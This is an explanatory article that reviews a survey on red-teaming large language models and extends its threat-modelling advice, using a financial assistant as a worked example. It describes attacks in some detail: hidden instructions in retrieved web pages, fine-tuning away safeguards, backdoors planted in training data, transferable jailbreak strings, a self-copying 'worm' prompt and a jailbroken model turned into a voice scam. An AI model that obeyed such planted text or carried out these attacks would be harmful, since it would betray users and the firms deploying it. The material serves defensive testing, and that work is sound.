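# Apurv Verma on red-teaming language models as an ongoing practice

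## The survey and what it means by red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary, to find failures that nobody has yet listed. The practice began in US military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate what the Soviet Union might do. A "red team" played the attacker, while a "blue team" defended and closed the gaps that the red team found. Security specialists later applied the method to computer networks and airports, and AI developers now use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) give this history at the start of *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a survey of attacks and defences. They advise development teams to decide who might attack a system, through which part and to what end, and then to test the whole application.

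Their case for using the method on language models starts from the difficulty of predicting what a model will do. Developers can predict fairly well that a better model will make fewer errors in guessing the next word, but they can't predict from this which abilities it will have or what it will write when someone asks it something strange. It may invent facts or reveal personal information, even when the user means no harm.

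The survey opens with a definition from a 2020 text by Vest and Tubberville, in which a red team emulates a real threat to train and measure the people, processes and technology of the defence. Work on language models often drops the people and processes from this older definition. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, for instance, describe red-teaming in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* as attacking models proactively to identify their vulnerabilities. A team could do this for weeks without learning whether anyone in the company would notice a real attack.

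### Apurv Verma and the making of the survey

Apurv Verma, the survey's lead author, works at Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, and is studying for a doctorate at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), which Verma wrote alone, lists both affiliations as of August 2026. A profile on the recruiting site Weekday places Verma at Bloomberg Law and, before that, at Amazon, working on fairness in the Alexa voice assistant. The profile is a weak source because its text still describes Verma as working at Amazon, but Verma's publications fit it. The bibliography dblp lists two papers from 2022 that Verma wrote with Satyapriya Krishna, the survey's second author, one on measuring the fairness of text classifiers and one on reducing gender bias in small language models trained to imitate larger ones. A 2023 paper covers fairness in large language-understanding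 systems, and a 2025 paper covers how watermarking, a way of marking machine-written text, can damage a model's safety training.

Verma and colleagues report no new experiments in the survey. They call it a systematization of knowledge, a term from computer security for a paper that organizes existing research. Any success rate in it comes from someone else's test, often on a model that has since been replaced. They also don't describe a protocol for searching the literature, whereas a systematic review in medicine would need to give the databases, the search terms and the reasons for excluding papers. So if the survey has little on some kind of attack, a reader can't infer that the attack is rare.

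Such a gap can close quickly. In the first version of the survey, Verma and colleagues wrote that they could find no work on planting hidden triggers during a language model's earliest training. The revised reference list includes *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which Yiming Zhang and colleagues posted in October 2024, three months after the survey appeared.

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, dates that first version to 20 July 2024. The revision came out in May 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which publishes a paper as soon as review is complete and an editor has checked the final text. This kind of review can test whether the survey describes the field fairly, but it doesn't repeat the experiments the survey cites. A public reading list accompanies the survey. According to the list's Ecosyste.ms index entry, *awesome-red-teaming-llms*,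 it was started in April 2024 and, as of August 2025, had last been changed that June.

### The stages of a model's life

The survey bases its account of attacks on a simple four-stage picture of how developers build and deploy a language model.

In pre-training, the model learns general language skills from a very large amount of text. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, typically requests paired with suitable responses, so that it learns to follow requests. In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers as those people would, and the developers adjust the language model so that it gets higher scores. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. In the last stage, deployment,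 a company builds the model into a chatbot, an email program, a code-review tool or a service that analyses legal documents, often giving it direct access to the components around it.

Each stage involves different people and materials, so it gives attackers different openings. A stranger can type into a deployed chatbot, but corrupting the preference data of the third stage requires a position inside the project or influence over the people who supply the ratings.

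The stages don't always run once and in order, though. Customers often fine-tune a finished model again for their own purposes, and Verma and colleagues collect several studies in which this undid the earlier safety training. In one, Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 to 100 hostile training examples. Fine-tuning on commonly used datasets, with no hostile intent, could also weaken the safeguards. A company that fine-tunes a safety-trained model on its own documents should therefore treat the result as a new model, because the supplier's tests were run on the original.

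### Finding failures and measuring them

Most testing of language models is not red-teaming. In an ordinary benchmark, testers give the model a fixed set of tasks and check its output against reference answers, or have a person or a stronger model grade it. The score lets them compare different models or versions of the same model.

Verma and colleagues explain the difference between benchmarking and red-teaming with an analogy from software. Running a benchmark is like running unit and regression tests. A unit test checks one small part of a program against an expected result, and a regression test repeats an earlier test to check that a fixed bug has not returned. Red-teaming is like discovering bugs and writing new test cases for them.

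The analogy also shows why a team needs both fixed tests and red-teaming. A fixed test can detect only the failures its makers thought of. A red team can find others, but one successful attack doesn't show how often the failure occurs, or whether the next version of the model is better, because the next attackers will try different things. Someone has to turn the discovery into a test that can be run again. Ganguli and colleagues, whose 2022 work the survey describes, did this on a large scale. They gathered 38,961 attacks on models of several sizes and types and released them as a dataset. That many attacks let them compare the models, which they could not have done with a single attack. They found that models trained on human feedback became considerably harder to attack as they grew, while most other types showed no clear trend with size.

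In a later paper, Verma wrote a test for "citation on point", which is whether a cited case supports the claim a lawyer attaches to it. The survey had mentioned this as a risk that a general list of harms would omit but a legal application would need to include. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted them in controlled ways. Some corruptions replaced the cited case with a different one. Others changed only the page number, so that the citation pointed to a real page of the right case that did not support the claim. Fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then judged whether each citation was sound.

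The models caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept a citation because the topic matched. These models would have scored nearly 100% on a benchmark built only from swapped cases, and a law firm relying on it would not have known how often they miss a wrong page. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but it also rejected about a third of the valid citations there.

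These figures may partly reflect errors in the test itself. Three legal analysts checked a sample of 23 citations from each collection, and on average they agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the models' apparent misses may therefore be reasonable judgments, though that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between wrong cases and wrong pages. The study belongs to the second half of the analogy, the writing of new test cases. It isn't red-teaming in the strict sense, because nobody was attacking the models.

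The comparison with software is imperfect. A conventional program usually passes or fails a test the same way every time, whereas a language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions, and somebody must judge whether each answer counts as a failure. Verma and colleagues cite evidence that graders get this wrong, for example by counting an invented and useless answer as a real safety violation. They also cite Ren and colleagues, who found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A better score may mean only that the model has become more capable. Verma and colleagues repeat a warning from Feffer and colleagues that red-teaming "is not a panacea" and should be used alongside other kinds of evaluation and governance.

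### Three ways of sorting attacks

A red team needs a way to group the hundreds of published attacks, and the grouping it chooses affects what it will overlook. Verma and colleagues found that earlier surveys sorted attacks by harm or by technique, and they instead sorted them by the access an attacker needs.

| Attacks sorted by | Typical categories | Most useful to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
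| Harm | Hate speech, misinformation, privacy leaks | A policymaker judging whether a model is ready for release | Gives an engineer little idea where the failure arose |
| Technique | Manual, automated, algorithmic search | A security researcher choosing methods | Often lacks an account of who the attacker is |
| Access required | From typing into an application to controlling the training | A team deciding which part of a system to defend | Scatters a single harm over several classes |

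The assessments in the first two rows are largely the authors' own. They argue that sorting attacks by technique misses differences between them and usually comes without a threat model, which states the harms to test for and what an adversary wants, knows and can do. They prefer sorting by access because it makes an adversary's capabilities clear and lets practitioners concentrate their defences on the most vulnerable entry points, the parts of a system through which an attack can enter. They add that the scheme is close to the vocabulary machine-learning engineers already use.

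These are sensible reasons, but they are about convenience. The survey includes no comparison in which teams that sorted by access found more failures than teams that sorted another way.

The weakness in the last row is an inference from the survey's own material. Training data, for example, can leak in different ways. Nasr and colleagues extracted it from ChatGPT by querying the public service, while Debenedetti and colleagues showed that a filter for removing duplicate text can reveal whether a particular document was in the training set. The second is a side channel, an unintended leak of information caused by an ordinary design choice. A team worried mainly about privacy would have to collect such cases from different parts of the scheme, and Verma and colleagues concede that they grouped the finer subdivisions loosely. They also recommend listing the harms for each application, which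 partly solves the problem. In practice a team would need both that list and the ranking by access.

Some attacks happen in two steps. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a hidden trigger during training, and later a person sets it off with an ordinary message. The survey classifies an attack by the highest level of access that either step requires, so a backdoor counts as an attack on training. That is right for deciding who could plant the trigger. But a team that tests only the training pipeline would never see the message that sets it off, because that message comes through the same text box as any other.

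Other reviews divide the field differently. *Red teaming large language models*, a peer-reviewed survey, sorts attacks into five classes: prompt-based attacks, data manipulation, model exploitation, information extraction and model degradation. The first two classes describe methods and the last two describe results, so one attack could easily belong to two classes. Purpura and colleagues organise the literature around the components of a red-teaming system, which suits readers building one.

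### Scope, revision and the idea of an ongoing practice

Verma and colleagues exclude vulnerabilities in programming languages, conventional cybersecurity exploits, malware hidden on AI development platforms, and attacks on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They refer readers elsewhere for a full treatment of bias, fairness and regulation, even though much of Verma's earlier work was on fairness.

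The boundaries of the survey's scope are not entirely clear. The survey describes an experiment by Pelrine and colleagues on a fictional food-delivery service, in which the model passed a user's text unchecked to a database, leaving it open to a long-known kind of software attack. An application can have a conventional flaw that an attacker reaches only through the model, and a team that left conventional security to another department might miss it. The survey's exclusion of images matters more as more products accept them. A competing survey by Lin, Mu and colleagues does cover multimodal models, and a team whose product accepts images would need that survey or a similar one.

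The 2025 revision made the survey considerably more practical. It added advice to red teams after the discussion of most classes of attack, and tables of adversaries' capabilities and goals, which the first version had covered in a few paragraphs. The chapter on defences now includes instructions for the blue team, which the 2024 version hardly mentioned. The closing list of recommendations grew from six to nine, with new entries on recording harmless requests that a model refuses and on testing multi-turn conversations.

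Most of the language about repetition also dates from the revision. In the first version, the authors warned that repairs may be too narrow or may fail again in a later model, and mentioned scanners that could help with continuous monitoring. In the revision, they write of a "continuous improvement cycle" between attackers and defenders, tell blue teams to re-test their repairs systematically, and place red-teaming throughout a model's development. They do not argue for "ongoing practice" as a thesis under that name. The phrase is a reading of advice spread across the chapters on attacks, defences and effective red-teaming, where each piece of advice supports a more specific point.

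## Deciding what to test and whom to imitate

Testers without a plan tend to focus on weaknesses that are easy to find. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed published exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept probing the same kind of harm because the model failed easily there, which could leave harder areas untested. The survey recommends writing the threat model before testing starts, beginning with the harms.

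### What counts as harm

A team can start from existing lists. Verma and colleagues suggest the usage policies of suppliers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which set out what customers may not do with a model. They also name nine published risk lists, with categories such as sexual content, violence and hate. These lists suit a general chatbot, but a team with a narrower product has to add the risks of its own field. In legal work, these include unsupported citations. The survey's example from finance is investment advice that a system should not give.

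In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such a list for investment firms and their technology vendors. The study comes from Bloomberg and shares three authors with the survey, so it illustrates the survey's advice but isn't an independent check on it.

Their list has 14 categories. Three come from financial rules: disclosing confidential information, giving advice or steering transactions (which they call "financial services impartiality"), and misconduct such as insider dealing, market manipulation and bribery. Another three, defamation, discrimination and the exposure of personal data, would appear on many general lists. Five more cover offensive language, answers built on a false premise, material that would make a bad headline on social media, advice on non-financial matters, and irrelevant answers.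 One covers attempts to manipulate the system, and the last two cover rules specific to a jurisdiction or product.

The same answer can be harmless at one firm and serious at another. An assistant that gives financial advice adds little risk for a fund manager whose business is advice, but it may unintentionally make a software vendor a provider of financial advice.

Verma and colleagues sort harms using two terms from Feffer and colleagues. People agree on the definition and danger of a consentive risk, such as leaking private data, so they can judge the output without knowing the context. They disagree about dissentive risks, such as hate speech, which has many definitions, and instructions for building a bomb, which some people would accept because encyclopedias contain similar material.

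Feffer and colleagues add that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two. In finance, for example, anti-money-laundering law requires investment firms to collect clients' passports, so a compliance officer might properly ask an assistant for details that the assistant must withhold from a salesperson. A tester can write down in advance what counts as a failure for a clearly consentive risk, but for any other risk the team has to agree on who will judge the answers and what the judges need to know about the user.

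Verma and colleagues say in their survey that current safety datasets and benchmarks concentrate on consentive risks. This seems to conflict with a count by Feffer and colleagues, in which 69 of 104 research papers dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. The mismatch may arise because the count covered papers rather than datasets, and because the survey uses "dissentive" for risks that depend on context, which aren't quite the same as risks people disagree about. A team should still check what its chosen benchmark contains before relying on the survey's generalization.

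Some requests have dual intent. A security developer and a ransomware writer may both ask for an encryption function, for example. When Mazeika and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, they removed or altered requests that many people would make for good reasons, but a company can't remove such requests from its customers' questions. Gehrmann and colleagues count a remark about which penny stocks are easy to manipulate as a violation, yet a compliance analyst might want that information. The team has to refuse both users or serve both unless the system can tell them apart.

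A team can also ask how much harm a model adds beyond what a web search gives. *HarmBench* describes a test in which one author used Google to try to carry out 20 randomly chosen requests from each of three collections. The author succeeded with 55% of the requests from one older benchmark and 50% from another, but with none of the *HarmBench* requests that came with specific background material. The sample was small, and only one person did the searching. Comparing a model with web search is a good way to rank requests about drugs or weapons, but it matters less for some other harms. A firm that must not give investment advice is in trouble if its model gives it, even if the same advice is easy to find online.

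### What general lists miss

Gehrmann and colleagues also tested whether guardrails built on general lists would catch financial risks. A guardrail is a separate filter or model that checks a language model's inputs or outputs. The test data came from four red-teaming events on financial question-answering systems, where the testers had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance. At least three trained people labelled each text, and the majority label was used. The data included 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them unsafe.

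In their standard settings, four freely available guardrails caught between 7% and 22% of the unsafe inputs and between 1% and 12% of the unsafe outputs. The researchers then added the financial categories to the guardrails' instructions. With that change, ShieldGemma had the best result on inputs, catching 35%, but it also flagged 32.8% of 649 ordinary business questions, more than a working analyst would tolerate. Even a small rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. The researchers calculate that if one query in 10,000 is malicious and the filter wrongly flags 1% of queries, it blocks about 100 harmless ones for each attack it catches.

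The guardrails also did worse on harms they were designed for. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.94 on its developers' own test, but 0.34 on the "bad headline" category in the financial data. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were actually harmful.

These guardrails date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also left out a companion model built specifically to detect manipulation, so the low scores in that category (20% at best) are a little unfair. The main finding still seems safe: a team can't assume that a guardrail covers a risk just because someone has named the risk in its instructions.

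The collection contains only 10 unsafe inputs on discrimination and 46 on offensive language, partly because the events didn't target these harms and partly because participants were reluctant to write them. A team that needs more coverage of these harms would have to assign someone to test for them.

### Five entry points and four targets

After listing the harms, a red team works out how an attacker could cause them. Verma and colleagues describe the attacker's capabilities and aims for each entry point roughly as follows.

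| Entry point | What an attacker can do there | What the attacker may want |
|---|---|---|
| Application input | Write deceptive requests, exploit the application's context, try to override its instructions | Harmful content, unauthorized information, damage to a reputation |
| Model interface | Send requests by program, change generation settings, exploit side channels | Training data, the model's weights, a copy of the service |
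| In-context data | Plant or alter documents, web pages and examples the model reads; compromise tools it calls | Control of the applications that rely on this material, misinformation at scale |
| Model internals | Alter the model's internal activity, or how it splits up and selects text | Control of outputs, information held in its internal representations |
| Training process | Corrupt training data, change the training method, fine-tune away the safeguards | Lasting hidden triggers, weakened safety training |

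Attacks through application input or the model interface require only black-box access, the ability to use a model through its inputs and outputs. Attacks through model internals or the training process require what the survey calls transparent access, which means access to the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), internal activity and training. The survey calls an attack through in-context data an infusion attack, though most people call it indirect prompt injection.

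Attacks further down the table require more access and, according to Verma and colleagues, typically more skill and resources. This order fits attacks through in-context data less well. Corrupting web pages on a large scale takes long planning, and they expect it mainly from states. But they also cite a case in which a single web page with instructions in white text led Microsoft's Bing chat to offer someone a fraudulent gift-voucher link. Publishing a web page is easier than most attacks through the model interface, so a team that worked down the table in order could test for it too late. Outsiders can sometimes reach the training process too. If a supplier lets customers fine-tune a model, an attacker needs only an account to weaken its safeguards.

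The survey also lists four targets of attack, adapted from earlier work on machine-learning security. Confidentiality covers the owner's secrets, such as the model's weights or an application's hidden instructions. Privacy covers sensitive user data and confidential material used in training. An attack on integrity makes the system produce harmful or incorrect output, and an attack on availability makes it slow, low in quality or unreachable, for example by using up its quota of requests.

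Integrity is a broad category here, covering both a wrong revenue figure and the result of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to set aside its safety training or the application's instructions. Vassilev, presenting the classification used by the US standards institute NIST, makes misuse a separate goal, defined as deliberately getting round the restrictions set by the system's owner. NIST's version seems more useful for assigning work, since checking a revenue figure takes a financial analyst, while checking the result of a jailbreak may not.

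### Choosing adversaries

Verma and colleagues describe several adversaries and link most of them to an entry point. A hostile journalist types into the application, hoping for a false or embarrassing statement. Hobbyists can do the same, and those who program can also use the model interface. Insiders and state actors are the most likely to have transparent access. A state might also poison data on a large scale or query a commercial model to copy it.

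The survey's examples of an insider are a researcher on the red team and a participant in a red-teaming competition. Most companies would probably worry more about a resentful employee or a careless contractor. The survey gives no procedure for turning its examples into attacker personas, which are typical adversaries whose access and aims a tester adopts. A team has to decide for itself how many personas it needs and how to tell whether they are realistic.

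*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure, though for a narrower purpose. A language model rewrites a known harmful request as a particular character might phrase it. The description of an expert attacker covers occupation, background and behaviour, while the description of an ordinary user focuses on identity and circumstances. If the team has no character in mind, the program invents one, scores how well it suits the request and keeps it if it scores at least as high as the current one.

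Deng and colleagues started from up to 150 requests and tried the rewritten versions on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. Without personas, 15.3% of attacks succeeded on average. A "historical revisionist" persona, which moved requests into earlier periods, raised this to 25.7%. The stay-at-home mother and yoga instructor personas did slightly worse than no persona, at 14.3% and 13.3%. Invented expert personas reached 22.3% and produced more varied attacks than the method without personas. Deng and colleagues tentatively conclude that a stated motive helps an attack succeed, while everyday details mainly add variety. They tested only two hand-written personas of each kind, and they warn that the characters can be stereotypes.

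These characters all have the same access, however, and differ in how they phrase a request. The method could therefore add detail to the journalist or hobbyist persona, but it does not test what an insider could reach. In a companion study with 11 practitioners, people who wrote a persona as "I" were more reluctant to push towards harmful material than those who described someone else, which is easy to account for when briefing testers.

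### An illustrative example: the financial assistant

Suppose a firm offers clients an assistant that answers questions from retrieved financial documents. Five entry points and four targets make 20 combinations, though this calculation isn't from the survey.

The firm rents its model from a supplier and neither holds nor trains it. This rules out model internals and the training process, which removes eight combinations. Outsiders also can't reach the model interface or the stored embeddings, which removes four more and leaves eight. Embeddings are the numerical versions of documents that the assistant uses for searching, and they matter because researchers have reconstructed text from them.

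| Target | Through the client's question | Through a retrieved document |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The assistant reveals its hidden instructions | Planted text gets it to disclose unpublished research |
| Integrity | It recommends a share when it should give no advice | A doctored filing leads it to report false revenue |
| Availability | Very long requests exhaust the firm's quota | Planted text makes it refuse every question on a company |
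| Privacy | It reveals another client's holdings | Planted text gets it to include a client's details in an answer |

The eight combinations differ in size. Most of the 14 financial risks fall under integrity, so that row could take more work than the other three combined. Verma and colleagues also recommend combining tests guided by a risk list with open-ended attacks, so the firm should reserve some hours for attacks that aren't tied to any of the eight combinations.

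The model interface is excluded only because the personas are all outsiders. An employee with the firm's access key can reach it, so adding an insider persona brings the four combinations back. An outsider may also be able to open an account with the same supplier, develop a jailbreak there and then type it into the assistant. The attack would still arrive through the client's question, but a tester imitating a client should be allowed to prepare in the same way.

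The eight combinations removed because the supplier holds the model still pose risks to the firm. Someone may have planted a hidden trigger during training, and the survey cites work in which the effects of corrupting 0.1% of the earliest training data survived later safety training. The model may also have memorized personal data, or the supplier may release an update with weaker safeguards. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) adds the use of copyrighted material and data leaks through a cloud provider. According to the OECD, NIST's taxonomy includes supply-chain attacks among attacks on generative AI.

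The firm can't inspect the training, but it can ask the supplier what tests it ran, write duties into the contract and watch for symptoms in the assistant's answers. It should record these risks and who is responsible for each, or leaving them out of its tests will look like a finding that they don't exist.

### Where the scheme fits badly

Verma and colleagues classify attacks through compromised tools in two different ways. Suppose an assistant calls an outside service for share prices and someone takes over that service. The survey's discussion of functions that a model can call places this attack under direct attacks, the class for application input and the model interface. Its table of capabilities places it under in-context data, with infusion attacks. If one group tests the interface and another tests the documents, each could reasonably think the other was responsible for the price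 service. Giving tools their own row would avoid this.

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that harm can occur without an adversary, but their tables describe only what adversaries can do and want. They leave out cases such as a client who asks a financial assistant an honest question and receives a made-up dividend figure, which may be the most common failure for such an assistant.

A guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) handles this case better. It defines a threat model as a description of the system, its vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including how people use the system. One of its two worked examples is a company assistant that can read and send email. Attackers hide instructions in a message, and the assistant sends them private company data. The other is a general chatbot that gives false legal information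 to ordinary users, some of whom may rely on it in court and face penalties. Both examples fit the same six headings: the system, its privileges, the people involved, the vulnerability, the consequences and a possible defence.

The heading for privileges is especially useful, because the damage from a planted instruction depends on what the assistant can do afterwards. A team could also use it to record harm that a model starts on its own. The survey gives more detail on how attackers get in, so a team could use its entry points to find attacks and the six headings to describe them.

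Microsoft's red team uses a similar description in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), where the person testers imitate can be a scammer or a typical user who means no harm. The team also starts from possible consequences and works backwards to their causes. For the financial assistant, testers would start with a client who loses money on a false figure, then ask whether the figure could have come from a doctored filing, a bad retrieval or the model's own invention. Of these three causes, the survey's grid would lead testers only to the doctored filing.

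They also look at what the model can do, which can shorten the list. For example, a small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need tests with encoded attacks.

The choice of software can undermine a carefully defined scope, because each testing tool has a built-in threat model. CSET's guide covers 23 resources, 18 of which can run tests directly. Some offer a fixed set of attacks, which is convenient but can't adapt as a conversation develops. More than half of the tools use an AI model to judge the answers, and none explicitly supports human scoring. That is awkward for a firm mainly worried about unwanted investment advice, since whether an answer counts as advice can depend on who gave it and to whom.

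## Testing the whole application

### Who should test

Judging whether an answer counts as a failure often takes knowledge of the field, which affects whom a team should recruit. Verma and colleagues divide the testing by the access it requires. Anyone who can type into an application can attack it by hand, so for manual testing they suggest journalists, ethicists and legal scholars, who may not program but know what a damaging answer looks like in their own field. Automated testing requires writing software that sends requests to the model's interface, so Verma and colleagues assign it to technical people, from security researchers to hobbyist programmers.

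In 2022, Perez and colleagues built an early automated system in which one language model wrote the attacks, another answered them, and a classifier scanned the answers for harm. Such a system can try far more requests than a person can, but it will miss any harm the classifier doesn't recognize.

The survey's main argument for keeping people involved is that human attacks vary more. Kour and colleagues (2023) grouped successful attacks by meaning and found that human attacks covered several aspects of harm, while attacks written by a model clustered tightly. Li and colleagues (2024) found that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time in conversations of several turns, significantly more often than automated methods. Verma and colleagues conclude that attacks from automated tools still vary too little for the tools to find catastrophic errors as well as people can.

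Their own survey contains evidence against such a general conclusion. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues trained a generator whose attacks were about as diverse as those of human testers, and Hong and colleagues got more varied attacks by rewarding a generator for exploring. Clustering may therefore be a fault of particular generators. The models that wrote attacks in 2023 were also far weaker than those of 2026, so the size of the gap then is a poor guide to its size today. And a team doesn't always need variety. If it already knows about a weakness, a few hundred similar attacks will show how often the system fails.

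People have also supplied many of the ideas that programs later developed. For example, someone posted a well-known role-playing jailbreak on Reddit, and it inspired two research groups to build automated methods. This is a good reason to maintain a community of trusted testers, as the survey advises. They may notice new kinds of attack sooner, though Verma and colleagues don't measure how much sooner. The survey also recommends matching testers' backgrounds to the harms under test, and having someone settle disagreements between the people who label the answers.

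Microsoft's experience broadly supports using both people and programs. By October 2024 its red team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, too many to test entirely by hand. The team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of an attack, runs them and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that automated scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they had to call in experts. They also wanted people to judge how a chatbot responds to someone who is grieving or considering self-harm. Testers see a lot of disturbing material, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them stop when they need to and giving them mental health support.

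The team is reflecting on its own work with its own tool, and it didn't run the same operations with and without people. Still, the point about scoring suggests a change to the survey's division of labour, because domain experts are needed to judge the results of automated attacks as well as to write manual ones. For the financial assistant, a program could send thousands of questions overnight, but a compliance officer would still have to decide which answers amounted to investment advice.

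### Working with and without a list

Testing can be top-down or bottom-up, which Verma and colleagues call "taxonomy-guided" and "taxonomy-free". In top-down testing, the team lists the risks and has experts probe each one. In bottom-up testing, people or programs attack the system freely, and the team sorts the failures into categories afterwards. The survey's example of bottom-up testing is Ganguli and colleagues' large collection of attacks.

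A list lets a team report what it has covered, but it doesn't help the team find risks that aren't on it. Free attacks can reveal such risks, though their coverage depends on what interests the testers. Verma and colleagues suggest combining the two but don't say which should come first or how much time each should get. It probably makes sense to let testers attack freely before they see the list, because a list is hard to ignore after reading it, and then use the list to fill the gaps.

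Microsoft gives an example of a new risk being added to the list. Its testers suspected that newer models might be more persuasive than existing safety benchmarks allowed for. They jailbroke a model into accepting a scammer's objective and connected it to software for recognizing and producing speech, which gave them a working demonstration of an automated scam that could talk to its victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this kind of exploration as a way to define new categories of harm and build tests for them.

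### Attacks borrowed from other models

A team that rents its model can't search the weights for vulnerabilities, but it can search an openly available model and try the resulting attacks on its own system. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used software to find strings of text that made open models comply with harmful requests, and reported that the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

Verma and colleagues see this as a way to test commercial models without access to their weights. But they caution that researchers don't fully understand transfer, and that strings found on one model may not work reliably on others, especially models trained on human preferences. The closing recommendations omit this caution and cite the "demonstrated success" of transfer from open to commercial models as a reason to record which attacks transfer. Both statements can be true, since some attacks may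 transfer while others don't, but someone who reads only the recommendations will overestimate how reliably attacks transfer.

The citation for the caution is also doubtful. The survey cites the same reference elsewhere for attacks on watermarks, so one of the two citations is probably a mistake.

A borrowed attack that fails is weak evidence that the system is safe. If an attack worked on an open model, a tester still has to try it on the rented model to find out whether it works there. Results also go out of date. According to the survey, most of the hand-written attacks it covers no longer work on the latest commercial models.

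A team with little time should probably begin with simple attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as computationally intensive searches, and sometimes better. They add that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than machine-optimized strings, so ordinary attackers are more likely to use them.

### Failures outside the model

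Every attack described so far could succeed against a model on its own. Verma and colleagues argue that a red team must test the entire application, because the search system, filters and tools around a model create more ways for the application to fail.

The chatbot in Pelrine and colleagues' fictional food-delivery service could call functions that queried the company's database. The researchers first got it to disclose the details of those functions, then used it to pass a command to the database. Someone testing only the model would have seen it produce inoffensive text, which became dangerous when the application passed it to the database.

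A Bing user made a harmless request for the best films of 2022 and received a fraudulent voucher link. The instructions behind the link were hidden in a page that Bing retrieved, so testing the model without its search engine could not have revealed them. Microsoft's response was also partly outside the model. It published a guideline warning that sites with such hidden text might rank lower in its search results or disappear from them.

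The training-data leak that Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated came from a measure meant to protect privacy. Developers remove duplicate documents partly because a model is more likely to memorize text repeated in its training data. But if a filter keeps only one of two similar documents, the presence of one suggests that the other was removed, and an attacker can use this link to work out what the training set contained. A firm that rents its model can't inspect this filter, but it may have output filters of its own, for example to block copyrighted passages, and these can also leak information.

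Verma and colleagues therefore recommend testing the system as users will encounter it, with every guardrail switched on. There is a good case for also testing with the guardrails off. If a filter blocks every attack, the team learns nothing about what would happen when the filter fails, and the survey cites successful attacks on guardrail models. Reporting the two results separately would show how much the application depends on its filters.

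Microsoft's red team also tests complete systems. In one operation, its testers discovered an application's internal functions, got the model to write a script that used them, and ran the script to extract private user data. In another, they found that a video-processing application contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, which is widely used video software. A malicious file could have given an attacker access to internal resources. The survey excludes conventional flaws like this one, but Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft say a red team should look for both old and new kinds of weakness, which is the better scope for testing a real product.

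Some failures appear only when several models work together, so testing each model separately would miss them. Verma and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive agent misled a group of models that were supposed to improve their answers by debating. They also cite a "worm", text that gets a model to copy it into its output and so pass it on to other systems.

### Isolating the tools

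To limit the damage from planted instructions, Verma and colleagues recommend isolating the tools a model uses and mediating their interactions. Isolation means running each tool in a restricted environment where it can reach only the data and services it needs. Mediation means a separate component checks each request before passing it on.

A retrieved filing might contain an instruction to look up a client's holdings. In an isolated design, the component that reads filings has no access to client records. If the model then calls another tool to get those records, the checking component can check the call against the user's request and block it.

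Bullwinkel and colleagues give a good reason for designing a system this way. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output and may reveal any private information it receives. If that is right, developers can't rely on the model not to follow a planted instruction, and have to restrict what happens when it does. The developers of the video application took a similar approach. They updated the faulty software and also moved it to an isolated environment without access to network resources.

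Isolation does little against false information. If someone falsifies the revenue figure in a filing, the assistant can repeat the false figure without crossing any boundary, because it is supposed to pass figures from filings to users. A red team should test for this separately.

### Extending red-teaming to the whole project

Some researchers want red-teaming to cover more than the finished application. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the practice has become a search for flaws in models and has lost its original purpose of questioning plans. They propose red-teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

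At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At retirement, it would check for private data left in backups and for people or systems that still depend on the old product. The survey's model life cycle runs from pre-training to deployment, so it leaves out both stages.

Majumdar and colleagues also make six recommendations, including studying how components interact, setting up shared channels for reporting flaws, and watching for gradual changes in behaviour after release. Much of this agrees with Verma and colleagues. Both groups want red-teaming throughout development, but Majumdar and colleagues also consider the organization, its incentives and the effects on society.

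The proposal rests on argument, with no experiment showing that teams working this way find more problems. It could also be hard to carry out. A red team that questions whether a product should exist needs the authority to be heard, which technical testers may not have, and a task this broad has no obvious end. However, the questions about inception and retirement take little effort to ask, and a firm could adopt them without the rest of the proposal.

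### When the model causes the harm

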